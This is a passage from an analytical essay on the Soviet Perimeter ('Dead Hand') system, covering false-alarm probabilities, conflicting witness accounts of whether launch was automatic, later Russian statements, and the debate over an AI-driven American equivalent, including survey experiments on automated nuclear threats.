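It is therefore unclear who judged the alarm, on what grounds, or how long it took. Information about the launch seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. Even if the leaders held a conference call, there is no account of them sending the preliminary command. The alarm most likely happened because Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached the people at the radar. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

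### How likely an alarm is to be real

In the first three cases, the people on duty doubted a computer warning of an attack. Simple arithmetic shows that doubting it was the right bet, though luck or bravery may also have played a part. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear attack.

Suppose that the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000. The sensors catch 99 per cent of attacks, and they also produce a serious false alarm once every two years, or 0.5 a year. The expected number of true alarms per year is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

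0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.5) ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2 per cent. Roughly 500 alarms out of 501 would be false, even though the sensors almost never miss an attack. What matters is how rare attacks are compared with false alarms. At the level of the missile display conferences the odds were much longer still. Duty officers held about 98 a year on possible threats to North America, and with that many false alarms only about 1 in 100,000 would be real.

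Now add a sensor of a second kind, such as a radar to check a satellite. Suppose that it confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000. The expected number of confirmed true alarms falls slightly, to 0.00099 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00094 a year, and the number of confirmed false ones falls to 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. The probability becomes

0.00094 / (0.00094 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.65

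or about 65 per cent. A second sensor that is hardly better than the first has made an attack more than 300 times as likely. This is still poor evidence for starting a nuclear war, since about one confirmed alarm in three would be false.

The second sensor helps even more when it detects nothing. On the same assumptions, an alarm has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real if a working second sensor doesn't confirm it. This was the situation in November 1979 and June 1980, so the officers had very good reason to doubt the alarms, provided that the other sensors were working and had had time to detect any missiles. Brown made a point of telling Carter that the satellites and radars had been operating normally.

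### Why the second sensor has to be independent

The calculation multiplies the two error rates, which is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. Satellite and radar errors are nearly independent because the two sensors detect different things. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm in an infrared detector but not in a radar, which measures echoes from solid objects. An old rocket body can cause a false alarm on radar, but it gives off no engine heat for an infrared detector to pick up.

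A confirmed alarm is much less likely to be real if a single fault can affect both sensors. Suppose that such a fault, for example test data in a computer that processes the signals from both, causes 1 in 100 serious false alarms. The second sensor then wrongly confirms about 1.1 per cent of false alarms instead of 0.1 per cent, and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real drops from 65 per cent to about 15 per cent. If the shared fault causes 1 in 10 false alarms, that chance is below 2 per cent.

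In November 1979 four command posts saw the same attack on their displays, which looked like strong confirmation, but all four displays depended on the same computers at NORAD. The direct lines from the satellites and radars provided the only independent check. In June 1980 a faulty chip changed the messages to each command post separately, so the displays showed different numbers of missiles, which revealed the fault. A slightly different failure that showed 200 missiles on every display would have been harder to recognise.

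The arithmetic also leaves out a limit of independent sensors. They protect against detecting a missile that isn't there, but the Norwegian rocket and the Soviet missiles in the training launch of March 1980 were real. A satellite and a radar could both have detected such a rocket correctly, and the people on duty would still have had to work out whose it was and where it was going.

### What judgement adds

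A person can use information that the sensors do not collect, such as the notice from Norway in 1995 or Petrov's knowledge in 1983 of how the software behaved and what an American attack would look like.

Petrov's point about the number of missiles shows how strong such evidence can be. If only 1 real attack in 100 began with about five missiles, but half of all false alarms looked like that, an alarm showing five missiles would be 50 times less likely to be real than an average one. The 0.2 per cent chance of a real attack from the first calculation would fall to about 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000, even without a second sensor.

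This reasoning fails when a false alarm looks like a real attack. The test scenario of November 1979 matched what the operators expected of a Soviet attack because its designers meant it to. An experienced officer judging by the pattern alone might have been more convinced than a novice that the attack was real.

Judgement can also make things worse, because it includes an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a leader in a severe crisis puts the chance of attack at 1 in 10 a year instead of 1 in 1,000. With the same sensors, a single alarm now seems about 17 per cent likely to be real, and a confirmed alarm more than 99 per cent. If the leader has overestimated the risk, two sensors that happen to fail together will look like near-certain proof of an attack.

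According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents, made a similar point about the American alarms. If they had coincided with a serious confrontation or real Soviet missile tests, officers might have been jumpier and sent the bombers into the air, or done something worse. The people on duty in 1979 and 1980 judged well, but at times when almost nobody expected an imminent war.

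## What has come out about Perimeter since 1991

The officers who dealt with the American false alarms had a decision to make, but it is harder to establish whether anyone inside Perimeter would have had one. Pentagon contractors heard detailed accounts of the system in Moscow in late 1992, but the public did not see them until 2009. By then, most people who knew of the system had learned about it from an October 1993 newspaper article and the writing that followed.

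In every account from a named witness, someone first had to switch the system on, so Perimeter could not start a war without a human decision. The witnesses disagree about what came next, in particular whether a second person had to decide whether to launch after the bombs had fallen.

### Four interviews in Moscow

Hines and colleagues worked for BDM, a defence contractor, and interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers about Cold War planning. Some of their records are transcripts of tapes, and others are based on handwritten notes. They tried to interview each man alone so that colleagues would not intimidate each other or agree on a common story, but this was not always possible.

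General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems and had overseen Perimeter's flight tests, was the first to describe the system. On 10 December 1992 Hines asked him about Carter's 1980 directive on targeting Soviet command posts. Korobushin said that such targeting would have been futile, because a system was in place that would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger it and command rockets would send out the codes, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button."

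Hines asked whether an earthquake could set off the system. Korobushin answered that it was not on and would be activated only during a crisis. If officers in a bunker had to approve the launch, the natural answer would have been that they would notice the mistake, which is roughly what Yarynich said when Thompson asked him a similar question years later. Korobushin mentioned only that the system was kept off outside a crisis, which suggests that he really did mean a system that needed no human approval once activated.

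Four days later Hines raised the subject with General Danilevich again, this time recording the conversation. The transcript, also in the study by Hines and colleagues, is confusing. Danilevich first said that "in the event of a hit, a missile was launched", which signalled the automatic use of the remaining weapons once seismic readings had shown a massive strike. He said the Americans had the same thing, but Hines objected that in the American system somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich replied, "Yes, that's right," and added that the missile was launched and the signal then went out automatically. He may have been agreeing that a person fired the Soviet rocket too, or only that a person fired the American one.

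When Hines came back to the question, Danilevich was clearer. He said that both countries had had such ideas, but that this was a dangerous business because "automation is automation". It could cause an accidental nuclear war, "so this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice". He thought the problem had better solutions, such as mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could not destroy, and several command centres able to send the order. His list of those centres ended with "the system of automatic missiles", so he apparently believed that the Soviet Union had the rockets but had not automated the decision to launch.

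Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser from 1967 to 1985 in the Communist Party department that supervised the defence industry, gave Hines the most detailed description in June 1993. He said the command missiles could be triggered in two ways. One was an ordinary order from the centre, for use when too little time remained for normal launch procedures. The other was the Dead Hand. A decision-maker at the centre would unblock a mechanism that normally prevented firing, and control would then pass to automatic triggers attached to each command missile. These relied on sensors for light, shock, radiation and air density. The expectation was that "all decision makers are dead when the command missiles automatically fire".

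Hines asked Katayev whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and Katayev said that they definitely were by the early 1980s. He is often cited as saying that the Dead Hand was operational, and he plainly thought the triggers were real, but his answer was about the rockets.

The last of the four, Viktor Surikov, was for many years deputy director of the main research institute of the Soviet missile industry. He told Hines and colleagues in September 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor system that would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented the design to his director, Yuri Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it, on Korobushin's advice according to Surikov, and the trigger "was never realized".

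### What each man was in a position to know

Two of these witnesses say that the automatic trigger existed and two say that it did not, but counting them is no use. Korobushin's interview took place in Katayev's office, with Katayev taking part, so Katayev's similar account six months later is weak confirmation. (Katayev's own interview took place at an institute that Surikov headed. Those two had every opportunity to compare notes and still disagreed.)

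The interviews also suggest that a senior Soviet official might not know about work outside his own office. Korobushin said that nobody had considered limited nuclear strikes, even in theory, and that he knew this from taking part in every nuclear exercise. Katayev said that the leadership had always rejected such strikes and that the generals only played with the idea "inside their own little box". Danilevich said that the General Staff had designed several, including one with six missiles for Europe and two for the United States, and that it did not normally involve the Rocket Forces in that planning. All three may have been telling the truth as they knew it. A confident statement about the Dead Hand is therefore most reliable when it concerns something the official would have learned in his own job.

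In his job, Surikov would have learned what became of his own design. He had no obvious reason to invent its rejection, since designers don't usually boast about work their customer rejected. He wasn't trying to make the Soviet Union look cautious either. In the same conversation, he insisted that its basic strategy had been to strike first, because the people who understood its command system did not trust it to survive an attack. But he may not have been able to rule out that the armed forces had installed somebody else's trigger.

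Katayev was further from the finished system. He told interviewers in May 1993 that his department dealt with developing weapons, organising their production and handing them over, and that what the army did with them afterwards was not the department's business. His department worked in the field that Baklanov supervised. He could easily have learned that Baklanov had approved an automatic trigger without hearing that Akhromeyev had rejected it. His description fits this reading because, unlike the system that Blair and Yarynich described, it has sensors beside each command missile and no bunker or duty officers. Katayev may have been remembering Surikov's proposal as a deployed system.

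Danilevich knew the General Staff's thinking better than anyone else Hines interviewed. He said he was one of four people at the controls in the command exercises of the 1980s. He would probably have known if the General Staff had meant to leave retaliation to a machine. But he was not an engineer, and he wanted to defend the institution he had served. In the same interview he said that the General Staff had never for a minute seriously considered a first strike, although he had just explained that its strategy in the 1960s was to pre-empt.

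Of the four, Korobushin had the best access, and his statement is the hardest to dismiss. But he had reasons to exaggerate. He brought up the system, with some anger, to show that an American strategy could not have worked, and he spoke of the Soviet control network in general as a triumph. He said it took 13 seconds to send a decision from Moscow to every launch site. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the Rocket Forces' scientific committee, was much less impressed with Soviet communications. He calculated that the country could have launched only 2 per cent of its missiles after a full-scale attack.

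Korobushin may also have opposed Surikov's trigger because he preferred another arrangement, such as the bunker. Hines dated Akhromeyev's rejection of the fully automatic version to after September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff. The whole chain was tested that November, and Perimeter probably entered service in January 1985. So Akhromeyev may have made his decision while the General Staff was settling the system's final form. But Hines only inferred the date, and nobody could check it with Akhromeyev, who had died in 1991.

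### Blair's article and Yarynich's answer

Less than a month after the Surikov interview, Blair published his account in the New York Times. The Independent reported it the next day with a reference to Dr Strangelove, the 1964 film about a doomsday machine. The newspaper noted that Blair, the former launch officer, had also worked at the Pentagon before he joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

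Blair wrote that the Soviet invention allowed thousands of warheads to be launched automatically if the top commanders were dead. But he also wrote that a small team had to be present in the radio bunker "to carry out certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was "totally automated". Whether the bunker was really automatic depends on what those procedures were. If the team only kept the generators running, it was in effect automatic, but if someone had to turn a key before the launch could happen, there was a human in the loop, although perhaps one who was not supposed to think about the decision. Blair had once held a similar job on a Minuteman crew, whose members also carry out mechanical procedures when a valid order arrives, but can physically refuse.

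Blair based his account on interviews. His article ends by urging both countries to take their nuclear forces off alert, and describing a frightening machine helped him make that case. But he did not single out Russia, and described American predelegation as the United States' own version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people authorised to launch.

In 1994 Yarynich replied in the same newspaper with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". At least one bibliography wrongly dates the article to 1 February 1993, eight months before the one it answered. The title fits his later interviews, in which he said Perimeter had safeguards and insisted that the people in the bunker were one of them.

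Yarynich, the Russian insider in this exchange, was one of the sources for Blair, the American analyst. According to a tribute published in West Hawaii Today after Yarynich's death in 2012, he cautiously gave Blair key details about the system in the early 1990s, when Russians were still guarded about such subjects. The tribute calls the system "quasi-automatic". So the two men were partly disagreeing about how to describe the same facts, with Blair describing a machine run by a few people and Yarynich stressing that it could not fire without them.

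Yarynich had visited the bunkers and was well placed to know, but he had conflicting motives. He thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, because it could deter only an enemy who had heard of it. According to Thompson (2009), he still wondered whether publicity would make it useful against future enemies. He nevertheless stressed that an officer might refuse, which counts in favour of his honesty because it makes retaliation less certain. On the other hand, he was proud that the system's designers had behaved responsibly and he feared an accidental launch, and the system was easier to defend if officers had a free choice.

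In 2003 Yarynich published *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* with the Center for Defense Information, a think tank that Blair then headed. The book became the main source for later reconstructions. Podvig cites it for the conditions under which the reserve command post could issue a launch order. But Yarynich's most important claim apparently did not convince him, since he writes that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the operators of that post would have had.

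It did not settle the question for others either. Burr and Savranskaya name two writers who held that the system had gone into service with an automatic trigger. The military historian Steven Zaloga did so in a 2002 book, and Blair did so in a newspaper article published the same year as Yarynich's book.

### The disclosures of 2009 and the Katayev papers

Three of the main publications on the subject appeared in September 2009, including Thompson's article and Hoffman's book, *The Dead Hand*. The book drew on Yarynich and on papers that Katayev had kept from his years in the party apparatus. In Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a system in which computers alone would order the launch, but eventually built one that left the order to a few duty officers underground. He uses the name Dead Hand only for the first idea and calls the system that was built Perimeter. This distinction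 is not widely known, and a Daily Kos interviewer who talked to him about the book began by asking about the Doomsday Machine.

The third publication was the BDM study itself, which the National Security Archive obtained and released. Burr and Savranskaya wrote in their introduction that it raised doubts about whether the automatic mechanism had ever become fully operational. They quoted Danilevich as saying the Soviets had considered such systems "too dangerous and unreliable", but those words come from the study's summary of his interview. In the transcript, he calls the idea dangerous several times but never unreliable, and he makes the confusing remarks about seismic readings that the summary omits.

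Katayev's papers are the only known evidence on this question that officials wrote down at the time. Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, in which the reserve command post would issue the launch order by itself once the conditions were met. The leaders would switch it on during a "threatening period", when war seemed close, and would tell the adversary it was on. Presumably the warning was meant to discourage a decapitating strike. According to Podvig, the papers show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this way.

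These papers are hard to reconcile with what Katayev told Hines. He may have misremembered in 1993, or he may have described how the automatic mode was supposed to work without making clear that the leaders had not adopted it. Either way, documents from the 1980s deserve more weight than his later recollections.

Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation before a launch order went out, even after contact with the leaders was lost. That is the most natural reading of the papers, but it goes slightly beyond what they establish. They show what officials had decided when they wrote them, but not what the Rocket Forces did afterwards or whether engineers had already installed equipment for a mode that the leaders declined to use.

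### Designed, deployed, and free to refuse

Popular accounts tend to conflate three claims: that engineers designed a fully automatic version, that the armed forces deployed it, and that the officers in the bunker had a real choice about whether to launch. Each could be true or false regardless of the others, except that the officers would have no choice under a fully automatic system.

The evidence for the design is good and comes from three largely independent sources. Surikov said that he had led the work, and he named the officials who approved it. Danilevich, who disliked the idea, confirmed that it had existed, and Katayev's papers record a discussion of something very similar. The engineers' progress is less clear, because none of the witnesses described a test in which sensors alone launched a command missile.

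The evidence on deployment is less firm, but the armed forces most likely deployed the command missiles, the sensors and the bunker without a mode in which the sensors could order a launch by themselves. Surikov and Danilevich both said that the idea had been turned down, and the papers support them. Korobushin, who should have known, said flatly that nobody needed to push a button. Katayev's account supports his, but it is probably based partly on Korobushin's or on a plan on paper. Korobushin's statement is a serious reason not to treat the matter as settled, and a single technical document could change the judgement.

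The claim that the officers were free to refuse has the weakest support, although many recent accounts present it as established. Yarynich is its only source, since Hoffman and Thompson both relied on him. Neither Korobushin nor Katayev mentioned any officers. Blair did, but he described their tasks as mechanical, and Podvig treats the question as open.

"Discretion" can also mean several things. The officers might have had standing orders to launch once the conditions were met, in which case refusing would have been physically possible but a breach of duty. They might have been told to weigh the evidence and decide. Or they might have had no clear instructions. Yarynich's remark that the people in the bunker "can" launch is consistent with all three. A written order to the duty crews would help more than any further interview, but no such order is public.

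If the automatic mode existed and the leaders had activated it, the only human decision would have come before the attack. Katayev said that whoever unblocked the mechanism would do so in an extremely threatening situation, expecting to be dead when the missiles fired. That person would be deciding to retaliate, but a machine would later determine whether the condition for retaliation had been met. If Yarynich was right, the leaders would instead have passed the decision to someone else when they activated the system.

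### Perimeter today

Blair wrote in 1993 that the system still existed and that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise it. Russian officials said little in public until December 2011, when the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He explained that if a retaliatory strike was necessary and the signal could not reach some of the launchers, the command could come from Perimeter's missiles. He was describing the relay, which nobody disputes, and did not say who would give the command.

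The US Defense Intelligence Agency was just as brief in its 2017 public report, *Russia Military Power*. It stated that Russia maintains the system so that a retaliatory launch can be ordered while the country is under nuclear attack. The agency may know far more, but its statement leaves open whether a person or a computer would give the order.

In November 2018, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Rocket Forces, told the Russian military weekly Zvezda that Perimeter was working and had even been improved. He did not explain the improvements, which might have been new rockets, better radios or more automation. The United States had just announced that it would leave the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, and Yesin feared that new American missiles in Europe could destroy much of Russia's arsenal in a first strike, leaving Perimeter able to launch only the missiles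 that survived.

The best-known recent mention of Perimeter came from Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president who is now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council. In the summer of 2025 he and Donald Trump were trading insults online about American ultimatums over the war in Ukraine. Trump called him a failed former president who should watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev advised Trump to remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. He described it, apparently as a joke, as something that does not exist in nature. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions", but did not say whether they were armed with nuclear missiles or only nuclear-powered.

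Medvedev has no known role in operating the system, and his post contained no information about it. The episode shows only that the name still works as a threat. It works partly because people imagine the fully automatic version, which has the weakest evidence.

Changes in Russia's published nuclear doctrine are more informative, though they concern a different question. The 2001 chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the doctrine then allowed Russia to strike first if an enemy attacked key parts of its warning or command system. The 2020 version, as Podvig quotes it, added that Russia might use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against itself or its allies. In November 2024 Russia widened this to data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which also includes aircraft and cruise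 missiles.

On their face, both texts allow launch on warning, which the Soviet Union had generally avoided. Podvig doubts that much has changed in practice. Such public statements may be meant to make an attacker less sure of the outcome, and the reasons that led Soviet planners to wait for explosions still apply. If Russia does intend to launch on warning, its leaders would give the order while still alive, and Perimeter would matter only if they failed to act in time.

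Both versions of the doctrine also state that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A strict reading rules out both a computer and the duty officers whose judgement Yarynich relied on. But a president who switched on Perimeter during a crisis could be said to have made the decision already, and the doctrine does not specify what happens if he dies before anyone knows whether the attack is real.

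## Whether automatic retaliation makes nuclear war less likely

Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, believed it made nuclear war less likely. Two American writers want the United States to have a similar system for much the same reason, but other researchers fear that a state could use one to bully its neighbours. Retaliation that nobody can prevent might calm the leaders who own the system, deter an enemy from attacking, or frighten an enemy into giving way. The first two effects would reduce the danger of war, while the third would increase it and leave the other side to avoid it.

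### Waiting out a doubtful alarm

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who saw an alarm and expected to die before he could respond had a strong reason to launch at once. If he was sure retaliation would follow anyway, he could wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", since the attackers would be punished whatever happened.

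*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 RAND paper on how the United States and Russia could inadvertently start a nuclear war, gives a similar account. It says the system was meant to make generals confident enough of retaliation to accept it instead of striking first or launching on warning. Barrett's sources include Blair, Hoffman and Thompson, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

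A simple model shows how much difference a backup could make. Carnegie Endowment (2019) reduces a president's situation to two variables: whether the attack is real and whether the president responds at once. Let *R* be the value the leader places on retaliating against a real attack, *C* the cost of launching on a false alarm, and *q* the chance that retaliation happens anyway if the leader waits and the attack is real. The four outcomes are then worth:

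| | Attack is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | *R* | −*C* |
| Wait | *qR* | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, launching at once is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and waiting is worth *pqR*. Launching at once is better only if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *q*)*R*)

The right-hand side is the threshold, meaning how sure the leader has to be before launching makes sense. It rises as the backup becomes more reliable:

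| Chance of retaliation after waiting (*q*) | Threshold if *C* = *R* | Threshold if *C* = 10*R* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.9% |

A leader who considers launching on a false alarm as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack would launch if an attack seemed slightly more likely than not and there was no automatic backup, but would need to be about 91 per cent sure if there was a backup that worked nine times in ten.

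The backup changes the decision only when the leader's estimate of the chance that an alarm is real falls between the old threshold and the new one. On the earlier illustrative figures for false alarms, a single alarm in a calm year is about 0.2 per cent likely to be real, which is too low to justify a launch with or without a backup. If a second sensor confirms the alarm, the likelihood rises to about 65 per cent, and the backup would make the leader wait. In a severe crisis, the leader would judge a confirmed alarm more than 99 per cent likely to be real. A backup with *q* = 0.9 would not make him wait, even though the crisis may have led him to overestimate the danger.

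The model assumes that an immediate launch is certain to succeed and has no value beyond retaliation. A leader who also hoped to destroy enemy missiles still in their silos would have another reason to launch immediately, which would lower the threshold. The model also assumes that the backup never fires by mistake. *q* represents what the leader believes, so belief in a system that would have failed when needed could still have restrained him.

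Setting *C* equal to *R* probably favours the argument too much. Launching on a false alarm would start an unnecessary nuclear war, whereas retaliating after a real attack would not save the people it had killed. Most people would therefore put *C* far above *R*, which makes the threshold high even without a backup. For a leader who sees no value in retaliating, *R* is zero and the threshold is 100 per cent. The argument matters most for leaders who badly want revenge, which is consistent with Zheleznyakov's remark about hotheads.

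The argument also conflicts with Perimeter's best-known safeguard, because *q* is lower if the officers in the bunker might refuse to launch. If the equipment works nine times in ten but the officers launch only half the time, *q* is 0.45, and the threshold with *C* = *R* is about 65 per cent instead of 91. Yarynich wanted Perimeter to reassure leaders that retaliation was certain, but he also said he didn't know whether he would push the button himself.

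There is little direct evidence that Perimeter restrained anyone. Thompson writes that it did so well during the hottest days of the Cold War, but it probably entered service only in January 1985, more than a year after Petrov's alarm and the arrival of the first Pershing missiles. No published account describes a Soviet leader who faced an alarm and waited because he trusted Perimeter. Under Soviet procedure, leaders were already supposed to wait for explosions before launching. Perimeter may have made that procedure easier to follow when they feared a strike on Moscow, but the case for this benefit consists of sound reasoning and the word of two insiders.

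### Why Moscow kept it secret

A system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Dr Strangelove makes this complaint to the Soviet ambassador in Stanley Kubrick's film, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from his line. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials in the Reagan administration knew about Perimeter. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state for most of his presidency, had never heard of it, and neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when the system was created. The United States, by contrast, had told the Soviet Union about Looking Glass, its flying command post.

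Soviet officers may have kept the system secret because they feared the Americans would work out how to disable it. The fear was reasonable, because its rockets and antennas would have been attractive targets. The Soviet armed forces also kept almost everything secret, though Thompson doubts that habit alone could explain such a harmful omission.

The restraint argument explains the secrecy better. A system meant to restrain Soviet leaders needs only their own confidence in it, so it works even if it is secret. Katayev's papers fit this explanation, because the mode that the leaders would have announced to the adversary was the fully automatic one, which they did not support. The version they probably did accept, with officers in a bunker, could restrain them without being announced. But the secrecy would also be expected if the military classified the system out of habit and never seriously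 considered announcing it.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, assert that the United States did learn of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. If they are right, the system deterred the attack it was built for. But they give no date, and their claim is hard to reconcile with Shultz's ignorance of Perimeter. Carter's 1980 directive had also pushed American planners toward targeting the Soviet leadership.

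An enemy does not need to know how a system works to be deterred by it. It may be enough to suspect that killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation. Perimeter could have had some deterrent effect since Blair's 1993 article, and more since Russia confirmed the system in 2011, but nobody has shown that it changed an American plan.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had both held nuclear-related jobs in the US government or military, published their case on War on the Rocks, a national security website. They worried that what they call attack-time compression might leave a president unable to give an order before the command system was destroyed. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Radar might not detect stealthy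 cruise missiles in time, because they can fly low and take roundabout routes.

They considered four solutions. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for example by moving its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could place its own fast missiles near its rivals, so that the rivals also had little time to respond and some reason to negotiate. Or it could let an AI system detect an attack, decide which of the president's pre-selected responses fitted, and order it.

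The article's argument is more qualified than its title suggests. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go. They said their main concern was not which option America chose.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024) argued more firmly for an American system in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* than they had five years earlier. They cited China's nuclear expansion and Russia's threats over Ukraine, and described their system in more detail. After an election, the president would review a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the response chosen for the scenario closest to the actual attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise the launch itself.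 During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint.

This solves the secrecy problem, since the system deters only an enemy that knows about it. More importantly, the American system would respond to weapons still in flight, whereas Perimeter, by most accounts, waited for nuclear explosions and for the loss of contact with the General Staff. The American system would be launch on warning, with the president's consent given in advance. The argument about restraint does not apply to it, because that argument relies on Perimeter's intended purpose of making it safer to wait, and an automatic response to warning would remove the chance to wait.

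Lowther and McGiffin rely on redundancy to prevent mistakes. Several algorithms of different designs would assess the same data, and a person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. They also point out that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950, and that redundant safety features kept any of them from causing a nuclear explosion.

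As with satellites and radars, this works only if the algorithms make different mistakes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm on simulated data because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Lowther and McGiffin reply in part that existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. That is a fair answer for recognising a rocket but not for recognising an attack, and algorithms trained on the same simulations could misidentify an attack in the same way.

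The rule that a person decides when the algorithms disagree also causes trouble, because that person has to decide in the few minutes that the system was supposed to save. If everyone with authority is dead, the system must either do nothing, in which case the decapitation strike has worked, or launch despite the disagreement.

### Whether the time is really shrinking

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise. A hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long distance, so the president would have more time. Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, could hit ports and coastal cities, but it could not reach the Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska and would probably not get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership there. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could threaten Washington, but they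 had been able to for decades. O'Brien thought Russia had built its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had also said.

This answers the argument about glide vehicles and torpedoes better than the one about a hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby. But even six minutes would not be a new problem. The United States has known since the Pentagon's 1981 study that a submarine attack could come too fast for the president to give any order, and it has not automated its response.

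O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information it would receive. An adversary has good reason to feed false data to sensors before a crisis and to attack the sensors and communications once fighting starts. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but an automated command system in a war would have no sure way to verify its data. If its designers made it tolerant of missing data, it might be no quicker or more dependable than the people it replaced. O'Brien did support using automation to sort intelligence, and gave the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet ship that American cameras photographed loading at a naval base with a nuclear warhead store and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over.

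He suggested mobile command posts, duplicate communications, or letters of last resort on American submarines in case the president was dead or unreachable. He also proposed restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, which would give a president hours more to decide. Horowitz told Field that a country with secure second-strike forces can tolerate losing some warning time because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that a country must suffer a first strike before it can launch a second. That is true, but firing on warning would not stop the warheads already on their way. It could reduce later attacks if it destroyed weapons the enemy had kept back, though that benefit would have to be large to justify the risk of firing on a false alarm.

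### Automation as a way to threaten

Schelling's argument about commitment also applies to a country that wants to take something from its neighbours. Everyone knows that human leaders can still change their minds, but a computer programmed to launch would do so even though it was suicidal.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automatic retaliation makes nuclear threats more effective. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Respondents in Britain read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin had publicly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

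In one version of the scenario, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed in both versions that the order was real, and in the automated version that the system was on.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether Britain should join in crossing it. They also asked about the risk of an accidental launch. The table shows how automating the threat changed the answers.

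| Sample | Credibility | Effectiveness | Perceived risk of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Higher: support for crossing the line about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

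The second survey was a harder test because it left out the sentences saying that Putin, or a computer, would make the final decision. The members of parliament also saw this milder wording. Because there were so few of them, each read both versions, in random order.

No effect was significant in all three samples. The members of parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, yet they put the chance of a Russian nuclear launch at about 39 per cent whether the threat was automated or under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less certain of their estimate when a machine was in control, or that they expected backing down to be easier to explain to voters. Either explanation is possible, but the experiment did not test them, and an effect this size in a sample of 117 could also be partly due to chance.

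*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how respondents reacted to a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicitly nuclear threat shifted the members of parliament by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line. Automating the threat as well shifted them by a further 0.18 points, about half as much.

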